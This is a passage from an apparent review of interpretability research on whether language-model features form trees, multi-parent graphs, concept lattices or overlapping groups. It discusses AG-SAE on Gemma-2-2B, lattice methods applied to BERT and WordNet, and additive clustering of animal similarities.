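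For each child c, AG-SAE retrieves 24 candidate parents and exhaustively searches 12 of them, which gives 298 possible sets of one to three parents. A set P must pass four tests.

The first is coverage. All the parents must be active together on at least 40% of the child's inputs:

Pr(every p in P is active | c is active) ≥ 0.40.

The second test compares what the parents jointly contribute to the reconstruction with what the child contributes. With a_i as the activation of feature i and d_i as its decoder direction, the score is

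fit(c, P) = 1 − E‖a_c d_c − Σ_p a_p d_p‖² / E‖a_c d_c‖²,

where the averages run over the inputs on which the child is active. A score of 1 means that the parents' contributions add up exactly to the child's. The empty set scores 0. The minimum score depends on a calibration with deliberately wrong parents and is never below 0.01.

Third, the child must add something of its own. Let err(S) be the smallest mean squared error with which the features in S can reconstruct the activation vector, given one non-negative weight per feature, on inputs where the child and all its parents are active. Then

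gain(c, P) = (err(P) − err(P ∪ {c})) / err(∅)

has to be at least 0.0003. A child that is an exact weighted sum of its parents has a gain of zero and fails.

Finally, the set's fit must be at least 0.001 higher than that of every smaller set it contains, including the empty set, and of every other candidate set of the same size.

In an invented example, the penguin feature contributes (1, 1, 1) on every penguin input, "bird" contributes (1, 0, 0) and "swimmer" contributes (0, 1, 0). The two parents together miss only the last coordinate, so their fit is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. Either parent alone has a fit of 0.33, so the pair is the better choice. If the activation vector is also (1, 1, 1), adding the child removes the remaining error, for a gain of 0.33. If a third feature, "feathered", duplicates "bird" exactly, adding it as a parent overshoots the first coordinate and lowers the fit to 0.33,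 so the test excludes it. But "feathered" and "swimmer" now fit exactly as well as "bird" and "swimmer". Neither pair's fit exceeds the other's by the required margin, so the penguin feature gets no parents. Exact ties should be rare in real data, but the example shows that a feature without parents in AG-SAE may still have more general features above it.

AG-SAE then builds the graph one child at a time, starting with the set that fits best. It adds all the links in a set at once and skips any set that would create a cycle.

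"Parent" therefore has a different meaning in AG-SAE than in Zhang and colleagues' work, where a parent's set includes the child's. In AG-SAE, a parent can be inactive on more than half of the child's inputs, but the parents' contributions must resemble the child's, which inclusion doesn't require. A feature for English text could be active on every penguin token and still not count as a parent of the penguin feature, because its direction explains little of that feature. AG-SAE's counts can't be compared directly with counts of nested sets, and a low count doesn't mean that few sets are nested.

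### Training with the graph

AG-SAE also uses the graph to change the features. For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues started from four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation vector on its own, but a feature's parents can come from any of the four. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. Find a parent set for every feature with the four tests.
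2. Keep this graph fixed and train the SAEs. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a structural term that rewards coverage, joint fit, an advantage over rival sets, and a distinct contribution from the child.
3. During this training, shift absorbed content from children back to their parents.
4. Examine the remaining reconstruction error on inputs where a child and all its parents are active. If the error keeps pointing in one direction, use an existing feature for it or add a new one.
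5. Discard the graph and find every parent set again.

The third step splits the child's direction into parts that point along its parents and a remainder r_c of its own:

d_c = Σ_p δ_cp d_p + r_c, with every δ_cp ≥ 0.

In the earlier example of absorption, the st feature had the direction (s + st)/√2 and fired at strength √2 on "stone". If the s feature is its parent, δ is 1/√2, so the parent's share of the contribution is √2 × 1/√2 = 1, which is how strongly "starts with s" was originally present. Splitting the direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged and identifies the content that belongs with the parent.

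The researchers tested this step alone by applying it once to an SAE they had already trained. One measure of absorption fell from 42.08% to 28.11%, while reconstruction and sparsity barely changed.

The cycle stops when no more than 5% of the parent sets change and the features' contributions change by no more than 10%. In the main experiment, the final changes were 3.06% and 9.25%. Training also has a budget, so that AG-SAE doesn't get more optimisation than the baselines.

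The structural loss makes the final graph partly a product of training. The first graph, which AG-SAE found before any structural training, had 3,125 features with parents, and the last had 7,091. The share of these features with several parents fell only slightly, from 25.0% to 23.55%, so the structural loss more than doubled the number of features with parents but did not favour several parents over one.

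### A toy model with known parents

Nobody knows the true parents of features in a real language model, so Shen and colleagues built artificial data from 24 features, of which eight have no parents, eight have one and eight have two. They also specified 32 decoys, which are relations that a poor method might count as correct. Four of these link features that are only correlated, 12 link a feature to an ancestor above its parent, and 16 include only one parent of a feature that has two.

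AG-SAE recovered all 24 features and all 24 parent sets, and it rejected all 32 decoys. An ordinary SAE also recovered all 24 features and reconstructed the data perfectly, so recovering features doesn't by itself show how they are related. Tree SAE and HSAE, which allow each feature only one parent, each found two of the eight single-parent sets.

Both designs missed all eight two-parent sets because a tree can name at most one of the two parents. The scoring penalizes them heavily for this, since it counts naming only one true parent as accepting a decoy. Their poor result on single parents is more informative, because a tree can represent those correctly.

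However, the data closely follow AG-SAE's assumptions. A child can be active only when all its parents are, which is the ideal case for the coverage test. The directions of related features are correlated and their strengths vary together, which helps the fit test. The experiment also used only one set of artificial features for all methods. It shows that AG-SAE can recover this kind of multi-parent structure when it exists, but not that a language model has such structure.

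### The graph in Gemma-2-2B

The main experiment used activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B on MiniPile, a varied collection of text. The final graph contained 30,720 features, and all but two of them were active. Of the active features:

- 19,912 (64.82%) were isolated, with neither parents nor children;
- 3,715 (12.09%) had children but no parents;
- 5,421 (17.65%) had one parent;
- 1,670 (5.44%) had several parents, 1,239 of them two and 431 three.

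Of the 7,091 features that have any parents, 1,670 (23.55%) have several. A defender of trees could point out that the other three quarters have only one, even under a method built to find more. But 1,670 features are too many to dismiss as odd cases, and a tree would have to drop at least one parent from each. The longest path in the graph had eight links, so the levels of generality don't simply follow the four dictionary sizes.

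To check the relations, the researchers froze the graph and sampled 800 single-parent, 400 two-parent and 400 three-parent relations. For methods limited to trees, they used only single-parent relations. They tested each relation in three ways. For predictive validity, they checked whether the parents predict the child's contribution on new activations better than smaller or rival sets of parents do. For non-redundancy, they checked whether the child still improves the reconstruction. For semantic validity, a language model judged whether the child's meaning falls under that of its parents. The table gives the percentage of relations that passed, with single-parent relations before the slash and multi-parent relations after it.

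| Method | Predictive | Non-redundant | Semantic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.75 / 97.00 | 97.00 / 91.88 | 76.88 / 75.00 | 69.56 |
| Ordinary SAEs, linked after training | 71.50 / 32.63 | 75.50 / 65.75 | 69.13 / 58.25 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka SAE, several parents | 60.38 / 35.38 | 66.25 / 57.00 | 30.38 / 35.00 | 25.44 |
| Matryoshka SAE, best parent only | 48.25 / – | 54.50 / – | 24.25 / – | 22.38 |
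| HSAE | 92.88 / – | 92.13 / – | 56.88 / – | 51.13 |
| Tree SAE | 24.63 / – | 24.13 / – | 23.25 / – | 18.75 |

The last column combines relations with different numbers of parents. Shen and colleagues also report that 65.50% of AG-SAE's two-parent relations and 64.75% of its three-parent relations passed all three tests. This implies that about 74% of its single-parent relations passed, which is the figure to compare with HSAE's 51.13%. AG-SAE does better than the tree methods even on relations that a tree can represent, so much of its advantage must come from how it selects and trains relations rather than from allowing several parents.

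The first two tests also largely repeat the criteria by which AG-SAE chose its relations. Using new data guards against overfitting, but the tests still favor AG-SAE over the baselines, which selected their links by other criteria. Only the semantic test is independent of the selection. On that test, AG-SAE leads the best baseline by 7.75 percentage points for single parents and by 16.75 points for multiple parents. The multi-parent lead in predictive validity is much larger, at 61.62 points.

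That test has its own weaknesses. The language model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote a label for each feature and later judged the relations. The method behind each relation was hidden from it, which prevents bias towards any method, but for multi-parent relations it was given only the labels. A plausible label can hide a feature's odd activations, and the model may repeat its labelling mistakes when it judges the relations, so human judges would be a useful check.

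In a further experiment, Shen and colleagues compared parent sets assembled from separately chosen links with parent sets chosen as a whole, using the same fixed dictionary and candidates for both. Choosing whole sets raised predictive validity for multi-parent relations from 34.80% to 66.13%, and the share that was also non-redundant from 31.68% to 64.25%. Since the features were identical, the gain can only come from how the parents were selected.

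Some improvement was expected, because the score is higher for sets that beat their subsets and the new procedure selects such sets. The more interesting result is the low starting point, where about two thirds of the sets assembled link by link failed on new data. Such a failure usually means that a smaller or different set would have predicted the child just as well. The multi-parent counts from SAEs linked after training may be inflated in the same way. Even when whole sets were chosen, a third of them failed. Training the dictionary on the graph and then finding the parent sets again raised predictive validity to 73.30%.

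### A feature for "appellant" and its three parents

One relation shows what these scores amount to. Feature 7707 responds to references to the appellant in a lawsuit. AG-SAE assigned it three parents:

- feature 5963, for expressions about appellate courts;
- feature 14785, for forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", including non-legal uses of "appeal";
- feature 3242, for the parties to a lawsuit.

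The researchers examined 4,910,199 token positions that they hadn't used to build the graph. The child was active on 484 of them, and all three parents were active on 442 of those, or 91.32%. The three parents were active together on 448 positions, and the child was active on 442 of those, or 98.66%. No single parent predicts the child nearly as well. The child was active on only 11.25% of the positions where feature 5963 was active, 38.44% of those for feature 14785 and 4.52% of those for feature 3242.

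These counts also show that the parents' activation sets don't form a tree. In a tree, all the sets that share an input are nested in a chain, so the positions common to the three parents would be those of the smallest one. The smallest parent, feature 14785, was active on more than 90% of the child's positions. Those shared positions make up 38.44% of the positions where the parent was active, so it must have been active on roughly 1,200. If the sets were nested, the three parents would have about 1,200 positions in common, but they have 448. A few noisy activations can't explain a gap this large, so at least two of the sets must overlap without either containing the other.

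The researchers gave each parent a weight, fitted on separate data, and measured how well the weighted sum predicted the child's contribution. Each parent improved the prediction.

| Parent set | Fit |
|---|---|
| All three parents | 0.5497 |
| Without 5963 | 0.4543 |
| Without 14785 | 0.4409 |
| Without 3242 | 0.3460 |
| Best single parent (14785) | 0.2452 |
| Best rival set of three | 0.4627 |

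A tree allows each feature only one parent, and keeping only the best one loses more than half of the fit. The litigation-party feature matters most within the set, but only 4.52% of its activations coincide with the child's, so a pairwise test based on similar activations could easily have missed it. The child also adds something beyond its parents, with a gain of 0.06177 on the 442 positions where all four features are active, or about 6% of the error when nothing is reconstructed.

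Shen and colleagues chose this example because its legal vocabulary is easy to interpret, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

### Several parents, or one composed feature?

A child that closely matches the combination of its parents may instead be a composed feature, like the one for red triangles mentioned earlier, which merges concepts that the model represents separately. A composed feature would look like an ideal multi-parent child, since it is active where both parents are and contributes roughly their sum. Bussmann and colleagues attribute composed features to the pressure for sparsity.

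AG-SAE's third test excludes a child that is exactly a weighted sum of its parents, but the required gain is only 0.03% of the error of reconstructing nothing, so a composed feature that deviates slightly from the sum could pass. The semantic test wouldn't exclude it either, because the judge is told to accept a child whose meaning is an intersection or combination of its parents' meanings. The "appellant" feature's gain is much larger than the minimum, which is evidence against it being a pure composite, but its activation set is almost the same as the intersection of its parents' sets.

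The links give this reading some support, since 99.67% of those in the Gemma graph connect features from different dictionaries, and each dictionary reconstructs the same activation vector independently. The fit test partly explains this high share, because within one dictionary, a child that reproduced its parents' contributions while they were active would add the same content twice. Many links may therefore reflect cases where one dictionary uses a single feature and another uses several. Such links would describe alternative ways to break down an activation, not necessarily relations between concepts in the model.

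Features with several parents are also most common in the smallest dictionary, where 48.34% of the features with parents have more than one, against 18.90% in the largest. This is surprising because the smallest dictionary should hold the broadest features. Links within a dictionary are rare, so nearly all the parents of these features must be in larger dictionaries. Perhaps the small SAE had no room for separate features and learned combinations that the larger ones split up. Two other results don't fit this explanation. Most links (71.80%) run from a smaller dictionary to a larger one, as one would expect if features progressed from general to specific, and features with children but no parents are most common in the smallest dictionary.

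Interventions on the model could help to separate the two readings, but Shen and colleagues used them to address a different question. For each letter of the alphabet, they found the feature that best indicates that a word starts with it. They then added this feature to the model's activations or removed it, and measured how the model's prediction of the letter changed. Adding a feature had an average effect of 4.79 logits (the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities), compared with 4.22 for features from an ordinary SAE. Removing one had an average effect of 3.91 logits, compared with 3.23. Both effects were stronger for 21 of the 26 letters. In a separate test on 13 features, continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps produced no such gain.

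The interventions show that AG-SAE's training makes these features more effective, but they don't test whether any feature needs several parents, because none of the comparisons limits AG-SAE to one parent per child. Reduced absorption is a plausible cause of the improvement, since first letters are the standard test case for absorption. A tree can also reduce absorption. The ordinary SAE scored 51.39 on that measure, the tree-based HSAE 10.24 and AG-SAE 9.16. A more relevant experiment would intervene on the parents of a feature such as "appellant" and check whether each affects the model's behaviour in the way the graph implies.

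Shen and colleagues repeated the main analysis on biomedical abstracts from PubMed and on a different model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base. Among features with any parent, 24.82% had several parents in the PubMed analysis and 32.81% did in the Qwen analysis. In both, more than 60% of the multi-parent relations passed all three validity tests. The pattern is therefore not limited to one model or body of text. A brief search in early October 2026 found no published reply and no replication by another group.

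## The view that concepts form a lattice of shared attributes

AG-SAE's graph only links features that an SAE has already learned. A concept lattice also contains combinations that have no feature of their own, but someone must first choose the table's rows and columns and decide what counts as a yes.

### From monkey neurons to image classifiers

In 2008, Endres and Földiák applied formal concept analysis to neural responses in *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*. They treated pictures as objects and neurons from a monkey's visual cortex as attributes. The monkey saw each picture for 55 milliseconds, and a picture had an attribute if that neuron's response to it passed a threshold. They built two tables, one with 364 pictures and 13 neurons and the other with 600 pictures and 12 neurons.

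Part of the first lattice contained only faces. Its general concepts, with three active neurons, introduced human and cartoon faces. Its most specific concepts, with seven active neurons, introduced mostly single monkey faces. In the second lattice, one concept was below both a group of faces and a group of roundish things. Endres and Földiák point out that hierarchical clustering would have forced a tree on these data.

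As a check, they randomly reassigned the pictures to the recorded responses. The lattice kept the same shape, but a naive observer could no longer name its groups, so the evidence came from what the groups contained rather than from the lattice's shape.

Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. They defined two attributes for each neuron in a network's last hidden layer, one for activations above a threshold and one for activations at or below it. They also gave each class a row, based on the weights connecting the neurons to it. To test how much the yes-or-no version loses, they assigned each image to the class with the most similar row and compared the result with the network's own answer. For networks with Tanh activations, which fall on both sides of zero, the two agreed on 94% to 98% of fruit pictures. For ResNet152V2,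 which uses ReLU activations, agreement fell from 99.9% with graded values to zero with yes-or-no values, so the choice of threshold can matter greatly even before a lattice is built.

The lattices also grow quickly as neurons are added. They had more than 126,000 concepts with 16 neurons and about 3.5 million or more with 32, far too many to inspect.

Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, use lattices as training targets, so that early layers of an image classifier learn attributes shared by many classes and later layers learn more specific ones. Their model reached 91.88% accuracy on ImageNet100, compared with 88.27% for a standard concept-based model. This result doesn't show that networks arrange concepts in a lattice without such training.

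### Reading a table from BERT's predictions

In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) extract the table from the predictions of BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. For example, in the sentence "The ___ is an animal that can ___", they put a behaviour in the second blank and read off the probability that BERT gives each animal name in the first. Repeating this for every behaviour fills a table with probabilities. For regions and their official languages, they fill in the region and read off the languages.

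They repeat this with three phrasings and take the average or the maximum. An object g then has attribute m if

(log p(g, m) − L) / (H − L) > α,

where L and H are the lowest and highest logarithms anywhere in the table. An α of about 0.6 worked best. If the probabilities ran from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, this would put the cut-off near 10⁻³·⁸, so an animal with a probability of only 0.02% would count as having the behaviour. The cut-off depends on the two most extreme entries, which means that adding one unusual animal could change the answers for others. Common words probably have an advantage as well, since BERT is likely to prefer "dog" to "ibex" for almost any behaviour.

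Xiong and Staab also explain how such a table could arise in training. If every sentence truthfully stated that some object has some attribute, then with enough sentences, counting which objects and attributes occur together would recover the table. They argue that BERT's training objective captures the same dependencies, so the model can learn a concept like "raptor" from sentences about flying and hunting without seeing a definition. They don't expect exact recovery from real text, which also contains false statements and omits many obvious truths.

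Xiong and Staab compiled three reference tables: 165 regions with 45 languages, 354 animals with 25 behaviours, and 122 diseases with 33 symptoms. They first measured how highly BERT ranked the correct entries by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BERT-base scored up to 0.842 on languages, against 0.340 for a baseline that compares the embeddings of the two words, but only up to 0.208 on animal behaviours. Xiong and Staab suggest this is because official languages are more common in BERT's training text. Another possible reason is that an animal has about ten behaviours in the table, while a region has barely more than one official language. If each true behaviour is ranked against the animal's other true behaviours, only one can come first, so even a perfect ranking gets a low score.

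They then tested whether the probabilities identify a concept's members, meaning the objects that have all of its attributes. BERT-large reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.709 on regions, compared with 0.231 for the baseline. Ordinary BERT models failed on diseases, but BioBERT, trained on biomedical text, scored 0.611.

The result for animals is less clear. With a smaller version of BERT and averaged phrasings, the F1 score rose from 0.292 for the baseline to 0.651. Mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, rose only from 0.382 to 0.396, so much of the F1 gain may come from a better cut-off rather than a better representation of animals.

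The lattice for regions contains a concept for places where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Xiong and Staab value such "latent" concepts because no existing human classification supplied them. However, a lattice includes this combination whenever both languages have a column and share a region. BERT supplies the individual entries, and a wrong entry can create a latent concept as easily as a correct one.

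### Attributes as half-spaces

The method suits masked models better than models such as GPT, which predict the next word and would need the blank at the end of the sentence. Xiong's 2026 Lattice Representation Hypothesis avoids this restriction because it uses activations instead of predictions. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold.

The objects are WordNet entries. Xiong averages the model's last hidden state over the tokens of each name for an entry, then averages the resulting vectors over all the entry's names. The vector for a German shepherd, for instance, combines "German shepherd", "German shepherd dog", "German police dog" and "alsatian".

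To find the direction for an attribute such as "can fly", he takes the objects that have it and the objects that lack it, and computes

d_m = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋).

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean vectors of the two groups, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how the vectors vary within each group, and λI is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The direction points from the non-fliers towards the fliers, with less weight on differences that are also common within either group. The threshold τ_m is halfway between the groups' means along this direction.

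An object with vector v has the attribute if v · d_m ≥ τ_m. This condition cuts the space in two with a flat boundary, and each side is a half-space. A concept with the set of attributes Y occupies the region where all its half-spaces overlap:

R(Y) = { v : v · d_m ≥ τ_m for every m in Y }.

In a two-dimensional example, "feathers" is the right half of the plane and "flies" is the upper half. An eagle lies in the upper right quarter, a penguin in the lower right, a bat in the upper left and a salmon in the lower left. The concept "feathers and flies" is the upper right quarter. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so more specific concepts lie inside more general ones. The quarter lies inside both halves, and neither half contains the other, so a concept can have two parents. Park and colleagues represent "bird" as a vector, whereas here it is a region bounded by its attributes.

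If the attribute directions are linearly independent, one shift of all the vectors moves every threshold to zero. The regions become cones that start at a common point, which simplifies the formulas. Xiong acknowledges that some concepts, such as the months of the year, form a cycle and may not fit a direction with a threshold.

His main theorem uses a graded version of membership, σ(α(v · d_m − τ_m)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. An object counts as having the attribute if this value is at least δ. By the theorem, the resulting concepts always form a complete lattice.

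The grading doesn't affect this result. Requiring a value of at least δ only moves the threshold from τ_m to τ_m + ln(δ/(1 − δ))/α, and the outcome is still a yes-or-no table. Xiong notes in the proof that the rest is a standard result. Since even a randomly filled table has a concept lattice, the theorem can't show that language models are special.

### Scores for inclusion, meet and join

To compare concepts, Xiong doesn't build the lattice itself. He gives each concept A a profile, π_A, which lists the average projection of its vectors onto every attribute direction, and scales the profile to length 1. He then scores how well A fits inside B:

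inclusion(A in B) = Σ_m φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ_m φ(π_B(m)), with φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ).

On this view, A belongs under B if A has the attributes that are strong in B. The factor φ(π_B(m)) gives those attributes more weight, and σ(π_A(m)) measures how strongly A has them.

The scaling largely defeats this purpose. With 100 attributes, a profile of length 1 has entries of about ±0.1. Suppose half of B's entries are +0.1 and half are −0.1. The weights φ are then 0.744 and 0.644, so attributes that B lacks count almost as much as those it has. A scores 0.502 if its profile is identical to B's and 0.498 if it is exactly the opposite. If A has +0.1 on every attribute, it scores 0.525 whatever B's profile is. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the score depended mainly on how many attributes A has, and only slightly on which ones B has.

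The formulas for meet and join have a different problem. Xiong defines the meet of two concepts as the region R(Y_A ∪ Y_B), where an object must have all the attributes of both. That agrees with formal concept analysis. For the graded profiles, however, he uses

meet: π(m) = min(π_A(m), π_B(m)), join: π(m) = max(π_A(m), π_B(m)).

These appear to be the wrong way round. If the attributes are feathers, flying and swimming, "eagle" is (1, 1, 0) and "penguin" is (1, 0, 1). Their minimum is (1, 0, 0), or "feathers", which is their join. Their maximum is (1, 1, 1), the empty concept at the bottom of the lattice, which is their meet. Xiong's appendix also gives the intent of a join as the attributes that the concepts share, so the join should be the minimum.

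A likely source of the mix-up is fuzzy logic, where the minimum stands for "and" when the numbers measure how far an object belongs to each of two groups. Here the numbers describe the groups' attributes, and a group with more attributes has fewer members, so the maximum stands for "and" instead. The version Xiong published at ICLR 2026 still contains both the definition and the conflicting formula.

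### The WordNet experiments

Xiong tested the hypothesis on five WordNet domains: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet has no attributes of this kind, so Xiong used GPT-4o to list attributes for each domain and then mark which objects had them. The main experiments used LLaMA3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

The first experiment tested whether a direction and a threshold reproduce GPT-4o's table. The second used the inclusion score to predict which concepts fall under which others in WordNet. The baselines were random directions, which mostly scored between 45 and 50, and a simpler method based on mean embeddings. The results table gives F1 scores for LLaMA3.1-8B in percent, with Xiong's method before the slash and the mean-embedding baseline after it.

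| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Attribute recovery | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 / 63.7 | 77.1 / 66.7 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 / 63.3 | 70.4 / 63.8 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 / 68.1 | 75.4 / 55.7 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 / 63.9 | 68.3 / 59.1 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 / 68.4 | 69.6 / 56.8 |

The best attribute recovery score was 83.2, for Gemma-7B on both animals and plants, and the best inclusion score was the 77.1 in the table. With Mistral-7B on plants, Xiong's method scored 57.1 on inclusion, below the mean-embedding baseline's 60.5, although he states that it beats the baselines on inclusion in every domain.

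Results were weaker on events and cognition. Xiong attributes this to physical things having perceptible attributes, such as shape and habitat, while abstract concepts depend more on the situation. In his comparison of LLaMA-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did only slightly better on the physical domains but much better on the abstract ones, so the weaker results may be partly due to model size.

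The attribute results are the more convincing of the two sets, but the design limits them in two ways. First, GPT-4o supplied the answers, including 734,200 for the animal table alone, and Xiong reports no human check. The scores therefore partly measure agreement between language models that learned from similar text. Second, flat boundaries are very flexible in spaces with thousands of dimensions. When there are fewer objects than dimensions, as with the 2,506 food terms, a flat boundary can normally produce any division of the objects, even a meaningless one. Xiong mentions a training set but doesn't describe how he divided the objects. Fitting new directions to shuffled attribute labels and testing them on held-out objects would give a more informative baseline than random directions.

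An F1 score in the low eighties also leaves considerable room for error in a lattice. If the model got each attribute right with probability 0.85, independently of the others, it would get all five attributes of a concept right only 44% of the time. Xiong doesn't compare the lattice from GPT-4o's table with the lattice from the recovered table, a comparison that would show how much these errors affect the lattice.

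The method is further from recovering a whole hierarchy than its inclusion results suggest. About half of the tested pairs seem to have been true inclusions. On food, for example, two of the random baselines had a recall of 50.0 and an F1 score of 33.3, the scores a method gets by giving every pair the same answer when half the pairs are true. On a balanced set like this, an F1 score of 77.1 means that more than a fifth of the answers were wrong. True inclusions are rare among all animals, so if the method wrongly accepted a fifth of the false pairs, each animal would gain more than 1,400 false ancestors.

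### What lies under both "horse" and "zebra"

Xiong also lists the ten terms that best match the meet and join of several pairs. For horse and zebra, the join includes sensible terms such as "equid", "ungulate" and "mammal". The meet consists of words for horses, such as "pony", "stallion", "mare" and "foal", but it should be empty because nothing apart from rare hybrids belongs to both groups.

Other pairs have the same problem. The meet of dog and wolf contains "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle". The meet of sparrow and robin contains "songbird", which is more general than either and also appears in their join. These lists resemble collections of similar words. Xiong reads the horse terms as a refined intersection of the two categories, but a method that only found words close to one or both inputs would be just as likely to produce them.

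To test the method quantitatively, he sampled 200 pairs per domain that share both an ancestor and a descendant in WordNet, and checked how highly the method ranked the correct meet and join. This criterion rules out pairs like horse and zebra, which have no common descendant. The method did better than the random and mean-embedding baselines, especially on physical domains.

### Would a tree do as well?

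These experiments use two baselines, random directions and mean embeddings, and neither is a tree. Random directions contain no information about the concepts, and mean embeddings contain little about which concept is more general. A model that arranged animals in a perfect tree could beat both, so Xiong's results support some order from general to specific but don't favour a lattice over a tree.

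WordNet is also a poor place to look for the difference between a tree and a lattice. Xiong counts 7,473 hypernyms for the 7,342 animal entries. If these are direct links from an entry to a more general one, there are only about 130 more than a single tree would need, so fewer than 2% of the animals can have a second parent. A method that placed every animal under only one parent would therefore miss very few links.

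The test of meets has the same problem. In a tree, two groups share a descendant only if one contains the other. The animal hierarchy is nearly a tree, so most of the sampled pairs were probably nested, and finding what lies under both members of a nested pair doesn't require a lattice.

Attribute recovery gives stronger evidence of overlap. The groups "can fly" and "lays eggs" overlap, but neither contains the other, since bats fly without laying eggs and penguins lay eggs without flying. If a single direction for each attribute recovers it accurately, the model holds information about two groupings that no single tree can contain. This is evidence that attributes overlap, but it's compatible with a tree of kinds in which penguins belong under birds and share other properties with animals on different branches.

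Errors complicate even this evidence, because they tend to make trees look like lattices. If every animal with one attribute also has a second, broader attribute, the first group sits inside the second. But if the model wrongly omits the broader attribute for a single animal in the smaller group, the two groups only partly overlap, and the lattice gains a concept for the animals they share. With error rates of 15% or more over 100 attributes, many partial overlaps could arise this way. A fair test would count only those in excess of the number that such errors produce in a table with a known tree structure. It could also check, for the few WordNet entries with two unrelated parents, whether the model's inclusion score is as high for the second parent as for the first.

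## The view that features form overlapping groups without a hierarchy

Multi-parent graphs and concept lattices let a concept have more than one parent, but they still rank concepts from general to specific. Overlapping groups don't need this ranking, as in the earlier example of Paris, capital cities and fashion houses. Cognitive scientists debated this kind of structure before anyone looked for it in language models, using people's judgements about animals as evidence.

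### Fifty mammals and one tree

In 2009, Kemp and Tenenbaum modelled how people extend a new fact from one animal to another. For example, people who are told that horses have a certain enzyme in their blood can rate how likely another mammal is to have it. The model used people's average ratings of how well each of 85 properties applies to each of 50 mammals. They arranged the mammals in a tree and let properties spread along its branches, so that the link between two animals depends only on the length of the path between them. As McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe recount in *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy* (2016), this tree fitted judgements from several experiments better than the other structures Kemp and Tenenbaum considered.

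McClelland and colleagues reply that the tree leaves out similarities that are clear in the ratings. The tree groups the weasel with small mammals such as the raccoon, rat and squirrel. The weasel is almost as similar to the fox and some other predators, but they are in a different cluster, and the weasel can belong to only one.

They also cite experiments by Glick that used a different set of animals, including the rat, the fox and the weasel. The tree did not predict people's judgements about new properties well. Glick then collected similarity judgements for 50 mammals, 30 birds and 20 fish. People judged a bird and a mammal more alike if the two matched in size or ferocity. A tree with birds on one branch and mammals on another cannot express this, because a single path connects the branches and can carry only average values.

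A convincing tree can hide a grouping in the data. Suppose a table lists animals and their properties. The wolf and the deer share several mammal properties, the hawk and the dove share several bird properties, and the wolf and the hawk share "hunts". A second table is the same, except that the wolf and the hawk share nothing. Instead, one property separates the wolf from the deer, and an unrelated one separates the hawk from the dove. Hierarchical clustering produces the same tree for both tables, with mammals on one side and birds on the other.

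McClelland and colleagues distinguish the two cases with singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a weighted sum of dimensions. Each dimension places the animals on a scale and has a set of properties that go with it. The first table has a predator dimension that applies to both mammals and birds, while the second has one dimension within the mammals and another within the birds.

For the 50 mammals, they used a variant that allows each dimension only a few properties. The first four dimensions separated aquatic from land animals, predators from prey, large from small, and primates from most other mammals. The killer whale and the blue whale are close together on the first dimension and far apart on the second. Kemp and Tenenbaum's tree captured the aquatic animals and the primates but not predation or size.

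These labels should be treated with some caution, because the researchers settled on three properties per dimension after finding that this gave the clearest results, and the primate dimension combines having hands with living in trees. McClelland and colleagues also agree with Kemp and Tenenbaum in part, accepting that the tree captures many strong similarities and that the wider framework can represent cross-cutting groups. They object to inferring that the structure is a tree because a tree fits, and this objection applies equally to trees of SAE features.

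### Additive clustering on four animals

Additive clustering, which Shepard and Arabie introduced in 1979, represents crossing groups directly. Each group has a weight, and the similarity of two items is the summed weight of the groups they share:

s(i, j) = Σ_k w_k m_ik m_jk,

where w_k is the weight of group k and m_ik is 1 if item i belongs to it and 0 otherwise. (The full model also adds a constant to every pair.) An item can belong to any number of groups.

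For the eagle, penguin, bat and salmon in the earlier table, suppose the feathered group has a weight of 0.5, the flying group 0.3 and the swimming group 0.2. The eagle and the penguin share only feathers, so their similarity is 0.5. The similarities of the other pairs are calculated the same way.

| | penguin | bat | salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| penguin | | 0 | 0.2 |
| bat | | | 0 |

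No hierarchical clustering can reproduce these numbers. In such a clustering, the similarity of two items is the level at which they first fall into the same cluster. If the eagle joins the penguin at 0.5 and the bat at 0.3, then all three are in one cluster at 0.3, and the penguin and the bat must be at least that similar. In general, any three items must satisfy

s(i, k) ≥ min( s(i, j), s(j, k) ).

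Here the penguin and the bat score 0, which is below the smaller of 0.5 and 0.3.

Average linkage, a common form of hierarchical clustering, would first join the eagle and the penguin. It would then add the bat at 0.15, the mean of its similarities to the two. In the resulting tree, the bat is equally similar to both birds.

Kemp and Tenenbaum's tree has branches of varying length, which is a looser requirement, but the similarities among the four animals don't meet it either. There are three ways to divide the animals into two pairs. Adding the similarities within each pair gives 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for eagle–penguin and bat–salmon, 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for eagle–bat and penguin–salmon, and 0 + 0 = 0 for eagle–salmon and penguin–bat. If similarity fell in proportion to path length in a tree, the two lowest totals would be equal, but they are 0 and 0.5.

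However, additive clustering can fit any table of non-negative similarities if it uses enough groups. For example, four animals form six pairs, so six groups of two with suitable weights can reproduce all the similarities between them. A good fit is informative only when there are few groups compared with the number of pairs, and the researcher chooses how many groups to use. As with activation sets, an item's membership in several groups counts against a tree only if the groups cross.

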